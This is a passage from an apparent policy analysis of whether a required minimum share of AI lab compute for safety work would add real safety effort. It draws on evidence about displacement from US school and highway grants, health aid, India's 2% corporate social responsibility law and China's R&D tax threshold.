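The upper end of that is hard to take literally, and the six-year figure of $1.30 is probably a better guide to ordinary grants. Leduc and Wilson's *Fueling road spending with federal stimulus* also estimates that American highway spending would have fallen by roughly 20% from 2008 to 2011 without the grants. Spending stayed flat instead, which looked like proof that the states had used the grants to replace their own money. Flat safety spending at a lab could likewise hide a real effect of a spending requirement.

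### Why roads and schools differ

Biased comparisons explain much of the disagreement about highway grants. They don't explain why the results for highways and Title I differ, because the better studies of both use changes in grants that recipients did not choose. Time doesn't explain the difference either, since the effect of school grants disappeared over three years in Gordon's study, while the effect of highway grants grew over six.

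Local politics is a more likely reason. Road builders gain from highway contracts, so they have good reason to watch where the grant goes. Leduc and Wilson found that states whose politicians got a larger share of their campaign donations from the public works sector spent more out of each Recovery Act dollar. Poor children's parents make few campaign donations, and in many school districts residents pay for schools through local taxes they notice and dislike. *A predictive index for the flypaper effect* (Strumpf, 1998) suggests that how much a grant raises spending depends on how firmly voters control their local government, and uses administrative overhead as a rough gauge of that control.

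The length of a grant also affects how recipients spend it. States had 18 months to commit Recovery Act highway money, so they mostly resurfaced and widened existing roads. According to *Fiscal Responses to Education Funding Shocks*, Recovery Act money for schools increased the number of instructional support staff but hardly changed the number of teachers, because districts knew the money would not last. An AI company that expected a safety rule to lapse after two years would have a similar reason to fund short projects and avoid hiring permanent researchers.

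### Whether a label changes anything

State lotteries help separate the effect of a label from the effect of the money. Some states put their lottery profits in the general budget, and others reserve them for schools. The profits are much smaller than the school budget, so by Bradford and Oates's argument, reserving them should make no difference to school spending.

Evans and Zhang (2007), in *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures*, found that reserving lottery profits for schools increased school spending. Sixteen of the 38 lottery states reserved the profits for primary and secondary education. In those states, 50 to 70 cents of each dollar reached school districts, compared with about 30 cents where the profits went into the general budget. The districts spent at least 80% of what they received on schools, so each reserved dollar raised school spending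 by at least 40 to 56 cents. *Does Earmarking Matter?* reports a similar gap, with a reserved dollar adding about 36 cents more to school spending than an unreserved one.

A label worth 20 to 40 cents has a real effect, although some of it may reflect which states chose to use one, since a legislature that reserves its lottery money for schools may already care more about them. Pantuosco, Seyfried and Stonebraker, in *The Impact of Lotteries on State Education Expenditures*, also describe how a label can backfire. If a well-advertised education lottery persuades voters that the schools are taken care of, legislators can divert other school money with less risk. A company's published safety percentage might similarly reassure its critics.

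Earmarking money for a category can also change how it is spent within that category. *Supplement or Supplant?*, by Bell, Wehde and Stucky, finds that lottery money for higher education is associated with a slight rise in total state funding, a large rise in scholarships for good grades and a fall in grants for poor students. Someone who cared about access for poor students would consider the policy a failure despite the rise in total funding.

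Food benefits give cleaner evidence, because lobbying and elections don't affect household budgets. The American SNAP programme gives poor families money that they can spend only on groceries. In *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?* (2018), Justine Hastings and Jesse Shapiro tracked the purchases of nearly half a million households at a grocery chain. Each dollar of benefits raised spending on eligible food by 50 to 60 cents, and each dollar of cash raised it by far less. The difference held even for families whose usual grocery bill was larger than their benefits. Most recipients are in this group, and the restriction should not matter to them because they would spend that much on groceries anyway. Hastings and Shapiro think that families keep a mental account for food and treat the benefits as part of it.

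Mental accounts seem to weaken when one person decides on both accounts together. In *Mental Accounting in Portfolio Choice*, Choi, Laibson and Madrian studied a firm that at first let employees choose investments for their own pension contributions but not for the firm's matching contributions. Employees ignored the firm's choices when they made their own. After the firm let them choose both, they treated the two pots as one. An AI company that allocates all its compute in one quarterly meeting is closer to the second arrangement, so a safety label would probably protect its safety compute less than a grocery label protects a family's grocery budget.

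### Rules against substitution

Congress knew that districts might use Title I money to replace their own spending. From the start, the regulations said that grants should "supplement not supplant" local funds, but enforcement was weak. Federal auditors visited districts but did not make them repay misused money. Gordon quotes a 1970 complaint about what would be called relabelling under a safety floor. It accused the Bernalillo district in New Mexico of using Title I money for arts and crafts on the theory that they improved "small muscle" coordination.

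After a critical report by civil rights lawyers in 1969, Congress wrote into the law the principle that grants should add to a district's other school funding, not supplant it. Auditors came to check this one purchase at a time. They presumed that a district was supplanting if it used the grant for something the law already required, for something it had paid for from other funds the year before, or for something it gave other pupils from other funds. The district could rebut this by showing that it would have dropped the service without the grant. The safest uses of the grant were therefore visible extras, such as an aide who took children out of class for additional reading practice. The test did little to show whether the district was spending less on everything else.

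The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 requires districts to show that their method for dividing state and local money gives every Title I school as much as it would get without a grant. They no longer have to show that each cost is an extra. The new test is better because it concerns the school's ordinary budget rather than the paperwork for an aide. It also gives districts more freedom to spend the grant on what their schools need.

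But it would not catch the response that Gordon found. Suppose a district gives each school $6,000 per pupil from state and local funds, then receives Title I money averaging $100 per pupil across the district. It cuts the $6,000 to $5,900 at all its schools, whether or not they receive Title I, and lowers its taxes. The district passes because its method of allocating funds is neutral between schools. Total school spending has not risen, although the grant has moved some of it towards poorer schools.

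Congress intended a second rule, maintenance of effort, to catch this. It requires state and local funding to stay at or above 90% of the previous year's level, measured per pupil or in total, whichever favors the district. A district that falls short loses a proportionate part of its grant, but since 2015 only if it also fell short in one of the previous five years. The cut from $6,000 to $5,900 leaves the district at 98%, so it passes this rule too.

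The permitted cut is much larger than the grant. In Gordon's data the average pupil had about $5,460 of state and local money in 1992, so a district could have cut 10%, or $546 per pupil, in a single year. The median district's whole Title I grant was $99 per pupil. The baseline also falls with each cut, so a district that cut the maximum two years running would be at 81% of its original spending and still comply.

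The Recovery Act's version for highways was weaker still. Governors had to certify that their states would keep to their planned transport spending, but the deadline fell several weeks after they had learned how much they would get, and the federal government could do little to check whether they had adjusted their plans. A state that spent less than it had certified kept its whole grant and lost only its claim on money that other states had failed to use, which Leduc and Wilson put at less than 3% of a year's highway grants nationally. Highway spending held up anyway, but the rule probably had little to do with it.

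A similar rule for AI companies would have to apply to the safety work itself. The lab in the earlier example had an R&D budget of 100 and did 10 units of real safety work. If a law required it to keep total R&D at 90% of last year's level, it could close all its safety teams and still comply.

### From a grant to a floor

Unlike a grant, a safety floor brings no new money, so the two parts of the evidence don't apply equally well to it. The argument about non-binding conditions applies even more strongly. Suppose a law required the imaginary town to spend at least 6% of its residents' income on schools. The town already spends 8%, so nothing would change. The $1 million grant at least made residents richer and so added $80,000 to school spending, but a floor below current spending wouldn't have even that small income effect.

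A floor above current spending can raise school spending more than a grant does. If the law required 10%, the town would have to report $10 million of school spending, an increase of $2 million that costs the federal government nothing. But residents would have to pay for the increase with higher taxes or fewer services, so the town would have much more reason to cheat than if it had received a grant. It might move the public library into the school budget.

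The flypaper effect is a much less reliable guide. Some of its explanations don't apply inside a company. Moving chips between teams involves no tax, so Aragon's account gives no reason to expect chips assigned to safety teams to stay there. Inertia could even work against the floor. Grant money starts with the officials who run schools or roads, so if money tends to stay where it starts, inertia helps the grant serve its purpose. An AI company's chips start with the teams that train models and serve customers, and OpenAI's safety researchers had to ask for them.

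American states have also faced something closer to a spending floor. In the 1980s and 1990s the federal government ordered them to extend Medicaid, the health programme for the poor, to more people. A 2001 study by Katherine Baicker found, in Leduc and Wilson's summary, that the states paid for nearly all of the required increase by cutting other welfare programmes. Medicaid spending rose as required, but total state spending hardly changed.

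## Health aid to governments

Rich countries and charities give money to the governments of poorer countries to spend on health. A finance ministry that receives this aid can use it to pay for some of the clinics and move its own money elsewhere, as a town can with a school grant. In 2010, the medical journal *The Lancet* published an estimate that health aid reduced governments' own health spending by much or all of the aid's value, and researchers have argued about the size of the effect since.

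### The 2010 estimate

The estimate comes from Lu, Schneider and colleagues (2010), in *Public financing of health in developing countries*, who studied 111 countries from 1995 to 2006. To estimate what each government spent on health from its own resources, they took total government health spending from World Health Organization (WHO) or International Monetary Fund (IMF) figures and subtracted the aid that donors had given to that government. The records were poor. In low-income countries 44% of the WHO figures were missing, so they filled the gaps statistically, and the WHO and IMF figures had a correlation of only 0.65.

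Each additional dollar of aid to a government went with a fall in its own health spending of 46 cents in the WHO data and 43 cents in the IMF data. A correction for longer-term effects raised these to $1.14 and $1.01. The published range of $0.43 to $1.14 is therefore mostly a difference between the first year and the long run. The model assumes that this year's health budget depends partly on last year's. If *S* is a government's own health spending and *A* is the aid it receives, both as shares of national income, then in the WHO data

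$$S_t = \lambda S_{t-1} - 0.46\,A_t + \text{other factors}.$$

If annual health aid to a government rises permanently by a dollar, the government's own health spending falls by 46 cents in the first year. A fraction λ of each year's fall carries over into the next year's budget, so the total fall in annual spending approaches 0.46/(1 − λ) dollars. The two published WHO figures imply that λ is about 0.6.

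Lu and colleagues calculated that donors would have to give at least $1.75 to raise government health spending by $1. That figure is based on the 43-cent estimate. If the long-run estimates are right, aid would not raise government health spending at all, because governments would withdraw at least as much of their own money as donors gave.

By contrast, each dollar of aid to non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and other private bodies was associated with a rise of between 58 cents and $1.72 in the government's own health spending.

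### What the government would have spent

Developing countries' own health spending roughly doubled over the period. The claim behind these "falls" is that it would have grown faster with less aid, which nobody can observe.

Suppose a government spends $100 million of its own money on health. The next year, donors give it $20 million for health, and its own spending stays at $100 million. An auditor who compares the two years would find $20 million of additional health spending and no displacement. That finding is correct only if the government would also have spent $100 million in the second year without the aid, which the accounts don't show.

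| Own spending if there had been no aid | Own spending with aid | Displacement per dollar of aid |
|---|---|---|
| $90 million, because tax revenue was falling | $100 million | None; own spending is 50 cents higher |
| $100 million, the same as last year | $100 million | None |
| $107 million, roughly average growth for 1995–2006 | $100 million | 35 cents |
| $120 million, because the government had planned new hospitals | $100 million | $1, or full displacement |

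The accounts are identical in all four rows. In all four, the government would also satisfy a rule requiring it to maintain last year's spending. Such a rule would be even weaker at an AI company whose compute roughly triples each year, as OpenAI's did from 2023 to 2025. The company could comply by keeping its safety compute level, even if it would have provided far more without the rule.

Changes outside the health budget complicate the comparison further. The development economist Owen Barder points out in *Should we worry about fungibility of health aid?* that donors may fund more health aid by cutting other aid. If they move $20 million from roads to health, a government might sensibly move $20 million of its own from health to roads. The health accounts would then show that the aid had fully displaced government health spending, although total spending on each sector had not changed.

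### The dispute over the estimate

Researchers have to estimate the missing number by comparing countries and years with more aid to those with less. Critics have raised three objections to this comparison, and some have held up much better than others.

In May 2012 Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid, two physicians at Stanford, argued that a few extreme and unreliable data points had produced Lu and colleagues' result. They withdrew their essay the following month. In *Retraction* (2012), they explained that they had reported using "fixed effects", which compare each country with itself over time, but had published results from a regression without them. With fixed effects included, they got much the same answer as Lu and colleagues, so the outlier objection fails. The economist David Roodman had already spotted the likely error. In the Center for Global Development's *The Health Aid Fungibility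 Debate* (2012), he noted that dropping the suspicious data hardly changed the estimates in their table under the original method, and that the estimates changed because they had switched to another method.

Roodman's own objection was about cause and effect. Aid may lead governments to spend less on health, but donors may also send more aid to countries whose governments spend little. Lu and colleagues tried to separate these effects by using past aid and past spending to predict current aid. This works only if those past figures have no other connection with the current health budget. A standard test can reveal when that assumption fails, but the test becomes weak if researchers use too many past figures. Roodman, who had written a popular program for the method, got the team's data in January 2012 and used fewer past figures. The test then showed signs that the assumption was failing,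 he reports in the Center for Global Development's *The Aid Fungibility Debate and Medical Journal Peer Review* (2012).

The team replied that its finding held up with new data and in many other models. This is good evidence for the correlation, which Roodman accepted might be real, but it does not answer his objection about causation. He showed that the 2010 paper had not established what caused the correlation.

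The remaining objection concerns aid that never enters the government's budget. Suppose the government in the example keeps spending $100 million, and a donor hires a contractor to build a $20 million hospital. The government's accounts still show $100 million. A researcher who assumes that they include the aid subtracts $20 million and concludes that the government's own spending has fallen to $80 million. This looks like full displacement, although the government has cut nothing. If half of all aid bypassed the budget, this error alone would produce an estimate of about 50 cents of displacement per dollar, which is close to the first-year estimate of Lu and colleagues.

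The economist Nicolas Van de Sijpe, who developed this argument, reports in CSAE's *Fungibility and off-budget aid* that off-budget aid often made up more than half of the total in the countries for which he found figures. In *The fungibility of health aid reconsidered* (2013), he reanalysed the *Lancet* data under a range of plausible assumptions. He no longer found full displacement, and often found little or no displacement even in the long run.

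The original team had already separated out aid to NGOs, which partly answers Van de Sijpe's objection because less of the remaining aid would have bypassed the budget. Dieleman, Graves and Hanlon (2013), in *The fungibility of health aid*, accepted that the distinction between budgeted aid and aid that bypasses the budget mattered, but judged that the data captured budgeted aid well enough. They added 23 countries and four more years, and still found displacement. The objection makes the size of the effect very uncertain, and full displacement can't be treated as established, but it doesn't show that governments displace nothing.

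An average also hides large differences between countries. After their retraction, Batniji and Bendavid (2013), in *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement*, pointed to countries where the government's own health spending stayed level or rose as aid increased. They also cited research in Rwanda, Honduras and Thailand suggesting that governments spent more of their own money on HIV when donors spent more. They suspected that aid is harder to displace when it extends a programme than when it pays for something the government already funds. For the same reason, a safety floor that counted only new kinds of work might be harder to offset, though it would give companies an incentive to neglect useful existing work.

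Displaced aid isn't necessarily wasted, since a government may use the freed money for schools or clean water. Batniji and Bendavid mention an analysis of many types of aid in which money that stayed in its intended sector did no more to raise growth or reduce infant mortality than money that moved to other uses. Displacement is more worrying at an AI company, which may well give any chips that a safety requirement frees to the teams building more capable models.

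### Newer estimates and the cuts of 2025

The most recent large study, *Aid, Debt, IMF Conditionalities and Domestic Health Financing* (Federspiel and Borghi, 2026), finds a much smaller effect. It covers 105 countries from 2005 to 2019 and takes steps to avoid the problem Roodman identified. When health aid through the public sector rose by 1%, governments' own health spending fell by 0.026% the next year, with both measured relative to national income.

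The effect in dollars depends on how large the aid is relative to the government's own health spending. In the poorer countries of sub-Saharan Africa in 2006, governments' own health spending was slightly more than twice the health aid they received. At that ratio, 0.026% is equivalent to 5 or 6 cents for each dollar of aid. In a country that spends 20 times as much on health as it receives in health aid, it is 52 cents. The result disappears when money is measured per person and under some changes to the statistical method. The evidence as a whole best supports modest displacement, but nobody has a precise figure.

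Governments may also respond differently when aid falls. Dieleman and Hanlon (2014), in *Measuring the displacement and replacement of government health expenditure*, estimated the effects of increases and decreases separately, using data from 119 countries over 16 years. They found that governments cut their own health spending when aid rose, but they did not detect an increase when aid fell. Their estimate for decreases is too imprecise to rule out that governments replaced most of the lost aid. If the asymmetry is real, fluctuating aid is particularly harmful, because each rise lowers the government's own spending and the next fall doesn't restore it. A safety spending floor that rose and fell with a company's revenue could have the same effect on its voluntary safety work.

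The sudden aid cuts of 2025 let researchers study decreases directly. The United States paused its aid programmes in January and cancelled 83% of the contracts in March. The Center for Global Development's *Aid Cuts Are Not Leading to Reforms in Sub-Saharan Africa* examines the budgets of 18 countries that had relied heavily on American aid. Only Tanzania and Sierra Leone proposed raising more revenue to replace it. None took concrete steps to protect health by moving money from less important areas. However, budget documents can miss changes made during the year, and some governments may have been waiting to see whether the aid would return.

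*How African Governments Responded to the 2025 Aid Shock*, a wider survey by the Center for Global Development, collected 442 official statements and actions from 54 countries. The countries most dependent on aid generally responded least, and South Africa responded most. According to China Daily, South Africa reallocated more than $43 million and Nigeria provided $200 million. Think Global Health (2025) puts Nigeria's loss of health aid at more than $400 million, so even this relatively strong response covered less than half of the loss.

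The cuts show that governments don't quickly replace lost health aid, but not how much of their own health spending the aid had displaced. A government that had moved its own money out of health may have been unable to move it back if, by 2025, the money was paying teachers or servicing debts, which a poor government can't easily stop doing. Many of the cancelled programmes had also never been part of national budgets, so they were the kind of aid least likely to have displaced government spending.

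### Paying outside bodies

A safety floor might let a company meet its obligation by paying universities or independent institutes, or by donating compute to them. Studies of health aid offer some support for this approach. Lu and colleagues found that governments spent more on health when donors gave to NGOs, and Federspiel and Borghi found no sign that governments spent less. It is doubtful that the aid caused the increase, because donors may prefer to fund NGOs in countries where health spending is already growing. The finding that aid to NGOs does not displace government spending is more believable, since three separate research efforts support it.

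The likely reason is that governments often don't know about this money. A health ministry can't reduce its budget in response to a clinic that a foreign charity has funded without telling it. This explanation doesn't apply to a safety floor, because the company pays for the outside work itself and knows exactly how much it has bought. The managers who pay for that work also decide whether to cut back, whereas in the aid studies different parties make those two decisions.

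Suppose a lab does 20 units of safety work with its own staff, and a law requires it to fund 5 units of work by outside researchers. The lab could comply in full by cutting its own work to 15 units and paying for the 5. The outside researchers would have new money, and an auditor could confirm every payment, but the total safety work would still be 20 units. The swap might be worthwhile if outsiders were more willing to publish bad news. It might be harmful if the lab replaced staff who had access to its unreleased models with outsiders who did not.

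A single floor of 25 units covering both inside and outside work would prevent that swap if it counted all 20 units of existing work. The lab would have to keep those 20 and add 5, though it could still cut any work the floor didn't count.

Other funders might cut back as well. Federspiel and Borghi found that health aid through NGOs and private bodies was associated with slightly lower out-of-pocket spending by patients, even though governments did not spend less. That is good for patients, but if AI companies began making large payments to a safety institute, the foundations that now support it might decide it no longer needed them. Its budget would then grow by less than the companies paid.

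## India's 2% rule for company social spending

Since April 2014, section 135 of India's Companies Act has required large or profitable companies to spend at least 2% of their profits on corporate social responsibility (CSR), which in this law means causes such as schools, clinics and poverty relief. Like a safety floor, the rule makes companies use their own money. Total spending rose, but companies that had voluntarily been giving more than 2% cut back.

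### What the law requires

A company falls under section 135 if it has a net worth of at least 5 billion rupees, sales of at least 10 billion or a net profit of at least 50 million. In 2016 these thresholds were worth about $77 million, $154 million and $770,000. The 2% applies to the company's average pretax profit in India over the previous three years, so a company with steady losses owes nothing.

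Averaging gives a company less reason to hide profits in any one year, but it would badly weaken a spending floor for a fast-growing company. If an AI company's compute triples every year, its average over the previous three years is 16% of this year's total, so a 25% floor on that average would require only 4% of its current compute.

Companies can count spending on many causes, from education and health to the arts. But according to *Regulation-induced CSR* (Chhaochharia, Sen and Xu, 2022), they can't count spending that benefits their employees, or improvements tied to their own business, such as reducing pollution. An earlier version of the study, *Regulation induced CSR*, adds that pay for staff who work on CSR projects is an administrative expense, and that such expenses must stay below 5% of the total. An AI law could hardly copy these exclusions, because a lab's own staff do much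 of its safety research, on its own models.

The original rule was "comply or explain", so a company that spent less than 2% stayed within the law if its board published a reason. *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016) examines what the largest companies wrote in the first year. Of 53 with usable data, about a third had spent 2% or more, and nearly all the rest gave explanations, many thin. Some boards wrote that the rule was new, or that they had struggled to find worthy causes in time. A company that neither spent nor explained risked a fine of 10,000 rupees, about $150, plus 1,000 rupees a day, but Chhaochharia and colleagues write that the authorities punished almost nobody.

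Parliament tightened the rule in 2019 and 2020, and since January 2021 companies that underspend can no longer just explain why. A company must move unspent money for an ongoing project into a special account within 30 days of the end of the financial year, and then has three years to spend it. It must transfer any other unspent money to a government fund. A company that fails to transfer the money faces a fine of twice the missing amount, up to 10 million rupees (about $107,000). The fine is a weak threat to the biggest companies, whose obligations can be many times larger than that maximum.

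The government has since proposed loosening parts of the law. PRS Legislative Research's *The Corporate Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would double the profit threshold and let the government exempt classes of companies. The bill would also give companies 90 days instead of 30 to set aside unspent money, according to Mondaq's *Corporate Laws Amendment Bill 2026 introduced* (2026). A parliamentary committee objected in August that the bill gave no guidance on whom to exempt, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Joint Parliamentary Committee Report Summary* (2026). Parliament ended its session ten days later without passing the bill, as the list in Governance Now's *Monsoon session of parliament adjourns sine die* (2026) shows.

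In November the corporate affairs ministry also proposed to count employment schemes and a government internship programme as CSR, and to make impact assessments voluntary, according to Business Standard's *MCA seeks to broaden scope of CSR spending* (2026). A longer list of eligible activities makes it easier for a company to reach 2% with work it wanted to do anyway, and fewer assessments make this harder to detect.

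### What happened to spending

*The impact of mandated corporate social responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2018) tracks nearly 4,000 listed companies from 2012 to 2015 and compares those above the law's thresholds with those below. The working paper version gives more detail. After the law took effect, the share of covered companies reporting any CSR spending rose by about 33 percentage points relative to the others. Average spending rose by about 6 million rupees per covered company, roughly 9% of the average among companies that had reported any CSR spending the year before.

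Some of the spending that looks new in these figures may be old, because most companies didn't have to report CSR spending before the law and Dharmapala and Khanna counted a missing figure as zero. A company that had funded a clinic for ten years without reporting it would look like a new donor. When they used only the companies that reported a figure, they found a larger rise of 9.7 million rupees, but those companies had chosen to report, so they may differ from the rest.

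The 100 largest companies provide better evidence because India's securities regulator already required them to disclose CSR spending the year before the law began. Dharmapala and Khanna found both years' figures for 55 profitable companies in this group.

| Share of profits spent in 2014 | Companies | Average share, 2014 | Average share, 2015 | Total spending, 2014 (billion rupees) | Total spending, 2015 (billion rupees) |
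|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 45 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 14.1 | 22.6 |
| 2% or more | 10 | 2.7% | 2.2% | 16.4 | 13.0 |
| All | 55 | 1.2% | 1.6% | 30.6 | 35.6 |

Ten companies had provided more than half of the group's spending before the law, and they cut theirs by a fifth. Their cuts offset 40% of what the other 45 companies added, but the group's total still rose by 16%.

Rajgopal and Tantri (2023), in *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?*, also found that covered companies which had given voluntarily reduced their spending after the law. The size of the reduction is much less certain. An article from Columbia Business School, where Rajgopal teaches, cites an early draft that put it at 67%. The school's later brief, *What Happens When CSR Is Mandated?* (2022), gives 33%, and Chhaochharia and colleagues cite a 2022 draft with 27.8%. That last figure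 compares high spenders with low spenders, so some of it could come from low spenders increasing their spending under the law rather than high spenders cutting theirs.

The Columbia brief also concludes that the law reduced total CSR spending, which is hard to reconcile with the other studies. Chhaochharia and colleagues found that total reported spending roughly tripled when the law took effect, a rise of about 100 billion rupees a year. The brief may have applied a result about generous companies to all companies.

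### Other explanations for the cuts

A company may be among the high spenders because of one unusual year. If it gave heavily after a flood, for example, its spending would have fallen the next year with or without a law. Dharmapala and Khanna tested for this by looking at companies that had spent between 1 and 2%. These companies were already above the middle of the group, so a general return to normal levels should have lowered their spending, but it rose by an average of 0.4 percentage points.

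That test shows only that the law raised these companies' spending by more than any drift lowered it, and it provides little evidence about the ten at the top. The change in the distribution is stronger evidence. Spending was widely scattered in 2014, but in 2015 a large cluster of companies appeared at 2%, some of which had come down from above. Ordinary variation would not have produced a cluster at the figure set in the statute.

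Changes in profit don't explain much of the fall either. A company's CSR share drops if its profits grow while its giving stays the same, but the ten companies also spent fewer rupees. After Dharmapala and Khanna adjusted for changes in profit, the average share still fell by 0.38 percentage points, compared with 0.47 before the adjustment.

A change in definitions is harder to rule out. The 2014 figures come from before the legal list applied, so a company may have counted spending on staff welfare or cleaner factories that it had to leave out a year later. Some of the apparent cut would then come from the new definition. But Rajgopal and Tantri found that the former voluntary givers also advertised more, which a change in definitions would not explain. The cuts were probably real, though ten companies are too few to estimate their size reliably.

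### Why generous companies cut back

The usual explanation is signalling. A company that gave 4% when most gave nothing could show its customers that it was unusually public-spirited, or at least doing well enough to afford the gift. Once the law makes the others give 2%, a gift of 4% stands out less. Dharmapala and Khanna suggest that the generous company might have to give 8% to look as different as before. If that costs too much, it may give only 2%.

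This explanation is incomplete. Suppose a reputation for generosity is worth *R* to a company, measured as a percentage of profits. An indifferent company will copy a generous one unless copying costs it at least *R* more than the legal minimum *m*. To stay distinct, the generous company has to give

$$s = m + R.$$

If *R* is 4, the generous company gives 4% without a law and 6% with a 2% floor. Either way, it pays 4 points more than the indifferent company and gets the same reputation, so if this was worth doing without the law, it still is with it. In this simple version, a floor makes generous companies give more. They cut back only if something else changes, for example if each extra point of giving costs more than the last, or if the law reduces *R*.

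A fall in *R* is quite plausible. Customers may lose interest in CSR when every large company has a programme, or they may assume that all CSR spending is compulsory. The Columbia article quotes an Indian executive who said that giving used to build the company's reputation but "now it's just about legal compliance".

The evidence on advertising fits this story. Rajgopal and Tantri found that former voluntary givers spent more on advertising, while Dharmapala and Khanna found that the proportion of covered companies that advertised at all went down. The results concern different companies. Companies that have to start giving get some publicity from it and may need fewer adverts, but those that were already giving now get less publicity from their gifts and have to buy more. The extra advertising does not seem to have made up for the lost publicity, since Rajgopal and Tantri found that the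 former voluntary givers' share prices and operating performance declined.

The 2% figure itself may also have influenced spending. *Why comply with an unenforced policy?* (2020) argues that the law created a social norm around 2%, which led companies to raise their spending even though they faced no real threat of punishment. Such a norm can move spending toward 2% from above as well as from below, since a manager who wants to spend 0.5% now looks stingy and one who wants to spend 4% has to explain why the company is giving twice what Parliament thought reasonable. Dharmapala and Khanna mention a similar case from the United States, where a 1993 tax law limited the deduction for an executive's pay to $1 million. Some companies that had been paying their chief executives less then raised the salary to $1 million.

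### Two companies under the same floor

Whether a floor raises total giving depends on how much the companies already above it cut back. Take two companies with profits of 1,000 each, one giving 0.5% and the other 4%. Together they give 45, or 2.25% of their profits. A 2% floor requires the first to give 15 more and the second to give nothing more. If the first company gives exactly the required amount, and the extra 15 is real new spending, the total rises only if the second cuts its giving by less than 15.

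| | Low spender gives | High spender gives | Total | Average share | Additionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 5 | 40 | 45 | 2.25% | |
| High spender stays at 4% | 20 | 40 | 60 | 3% | 100% |
| High spender cuts to 2.5% | 20 | 25 | 45 | 2.25% | 0% |
| High spender cuts to 2% | 20 | 20 | 40 | 2% | −33% |

A regulator would record full compliance in all three cases. In the third, the law has reduced total spending, even though no company relabelled anything and the low spender did what Parliament wanted.

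The effect on total spending also depends on the companies' sizes. If both end up at 2%, the low spender rises by 1.5 percentage points and the high spender falls by 2, so the total rises only if the low spender's profits are more than a third larger than the high spender's. India's total rose largely because many companies had been giving little or nothing. The AI industry has only a few leading developers, so a change of policy at one of them could determine whether total safety spending rises or falls.

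### Whether the projects did any good

Reported spending could have tripled without helping anyone, because companies did not need an outside audit of their CSR figures and a dishonest company could pay a friendly charity that handed most of the money back. Chhaochharia and colleagues therefore looked for effects in schools, since education made up 35% of reported spending. Companies had to disclose where their projects were, and the government collects detailed data on every elementary school, so the researchers could compare districts that received more CSR money with similar districts in the same state that received less.

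Each additional million rupees (about $15,000) was associated with 138 more children in school for a year, six more teachers and four more toilets. That is 7,246 rupees per child. The median state government in a group of eight was spending 16,569 rupees per pupil, but this comparison makes the companies look slightly more efficient than they were, because adding a child to an existing school usually costs less than the average cost per pupil.

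Richer districts might have attracted both CSR money and pupils. Because companies tend to spend near home, the researchers checked this by looking at the districts whose companies had made the largest profits in 2009 to 2011, well before the law. Enrolment there rose relative to other districts from 2015, but not earlier.

Almost all the gains were in private schools that receive no state support. Chhaochharia and colleagues infer from this that neither government spending nor general prosperity caused the gains, since either should also have helped government schools. The inference about prosperity is doubtful, because families that get richer often move their children from government schools to private ones. The timing still suggests that the law was the cause. The estimated cost per child is less certain, but effects like these would be surprising if most of the reported spending had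 never happened.

Share prices also suggest that investors expected the law to cost companies money. Dharmapala and Khanna found that companies just above the profit threshold lost about 3% of their value relative to those just below it when news of a compulsory 2% rule first broke in August 2010. That result is only borderline significant, but *Does Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Create Shareholder Value?* (Manchiraju and Rajgopal, 2017) found a drop of 4.1%. Prices should have barely moved if investors had expected companies to comply by renaming what they already did.

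Most of this evidence comes from the comply-or-explain years, so it can't show what the 2021 penalties achieved. They may have had little room to raise total spending, since the earlier version of the school study found that companies' total spending was already close to what the law prescribed. A penalty for spending less than 2% also gives a company that spends 4% no reason to keep spending that much.

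### AI companies that already do more than others

If one lab devotes 4% of its compute to safety and another 15%, and a legislature sets a floor of 10%, the Indian evidence suggests that the first lab will do more and the second may do less. This shift could be harmful even if total safety compute stayed the same, because the second lab probably has the more experienced safety researchers and has already built the tools they need. However, the Indian school results came largely from companies with no previous interest in charity, so reluctant spenders can evidently do useful work.

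Voluntary effort may survive a required minimum better in AI than it did in India. Spending 2% of profits hardly affects whether a company beats its rivals, but spending 15% of compute might. Since the minimum would make rivals spend more too, a lab that had held back for fear of losing to them could go above 15%. Safety work also prevents accidents with the lab's own models, so the lab has reasons to do it besides reputation.

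Reputation still matters a good deal, particularly in hiring, as OpenAI's pledge showed. Publishing each lab's full share, instead of a pass or fail, would let a generous lab keep some of the credit. This might not be enough, because India's largest companies had to publish their figures before and after the law, and the most generous of them still cut their spending.

The height of the floor is probably more important. If the floor is above what every lab now spends, no lab can cut its safety share and still comply, which is an argument for something like the AI Futures Project's 25% over a modest first step of 5 or 10%. The risk of such cuts is greatest when a legislature compromises on a floor near the middle of current practice. It could add a rule that no lab may go below its own earlier share, but then the labs that had spent the largest shares on safety would face the strictest limits,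 and any lab that expected the law would have a reason to keep its share low until the baseline year had passed.

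## Chinese R&D thresholds and the EU climate budget

Studies of India's 2% rule had little direct evidence about relabelling, so they relied on signs such as school enrolment and share prices. For two other spending targets, there are estimates of how much reported spending belonged under another heading. China gives a tax cut to firms that report enough research and development, and about a quarter of the R&D reported by firms that responded to this incentive was probably relabelled spending. The European Union promised to spend a fifth of its budget on climate action, and its auditors found that about a third of the reported climate spending should not have counted. The Chinese firms seem to have misreported their costs, whereas the EU mostly followed counting rules that were too generous.

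### China's tax cut for R&D

Approved high-tech firms in China's InnoCom programme pay a 15% tax on profits. The standard rate was 33% until a 2008 reform lowered it to 25%. To qualify, a firm must spend a minimum share of its sales on R&D. Before the reform, this share was 5% for every firm. Afterwards, it was 6% for firms with annual sales below 50 million yuan (about $7.75 million), 4% for those with sales up to 200 million yuan, and 3% for larger ones.

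The lower rate applies to a firm's whole profit, so a small rise in R&D can cut its tax sharply. Suppose a firm has sales of 1 billion yuan, a profit of 100 million and R&D of 29 million, or 2.9% of sales. If it spends another million on R&D, it reaches 3% and its tax falls from 25 million to about 15 million. If it instead relabels a million yuan of office costs as R&D, it gets the same tax cut without spending more, though it risks getting caught. Economists call this kind of jump a notch. A safety floor of 25% with a fixed fine also creates one, because a lab at 24.9% can avoid the whole fine by raising its safety share by 0.1 percentage points.

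The government made the tax cut fairly hard to claim. At least 30% of a firm's workers must have a college degree, and 60% of its sales must come from high-tech products. Each applicant also goes through a special audit. Since 2008 the national science and finance ministries and the tax bureau have certified firms together, a job that local science officials used to do alone.

### Firms just above the threshold

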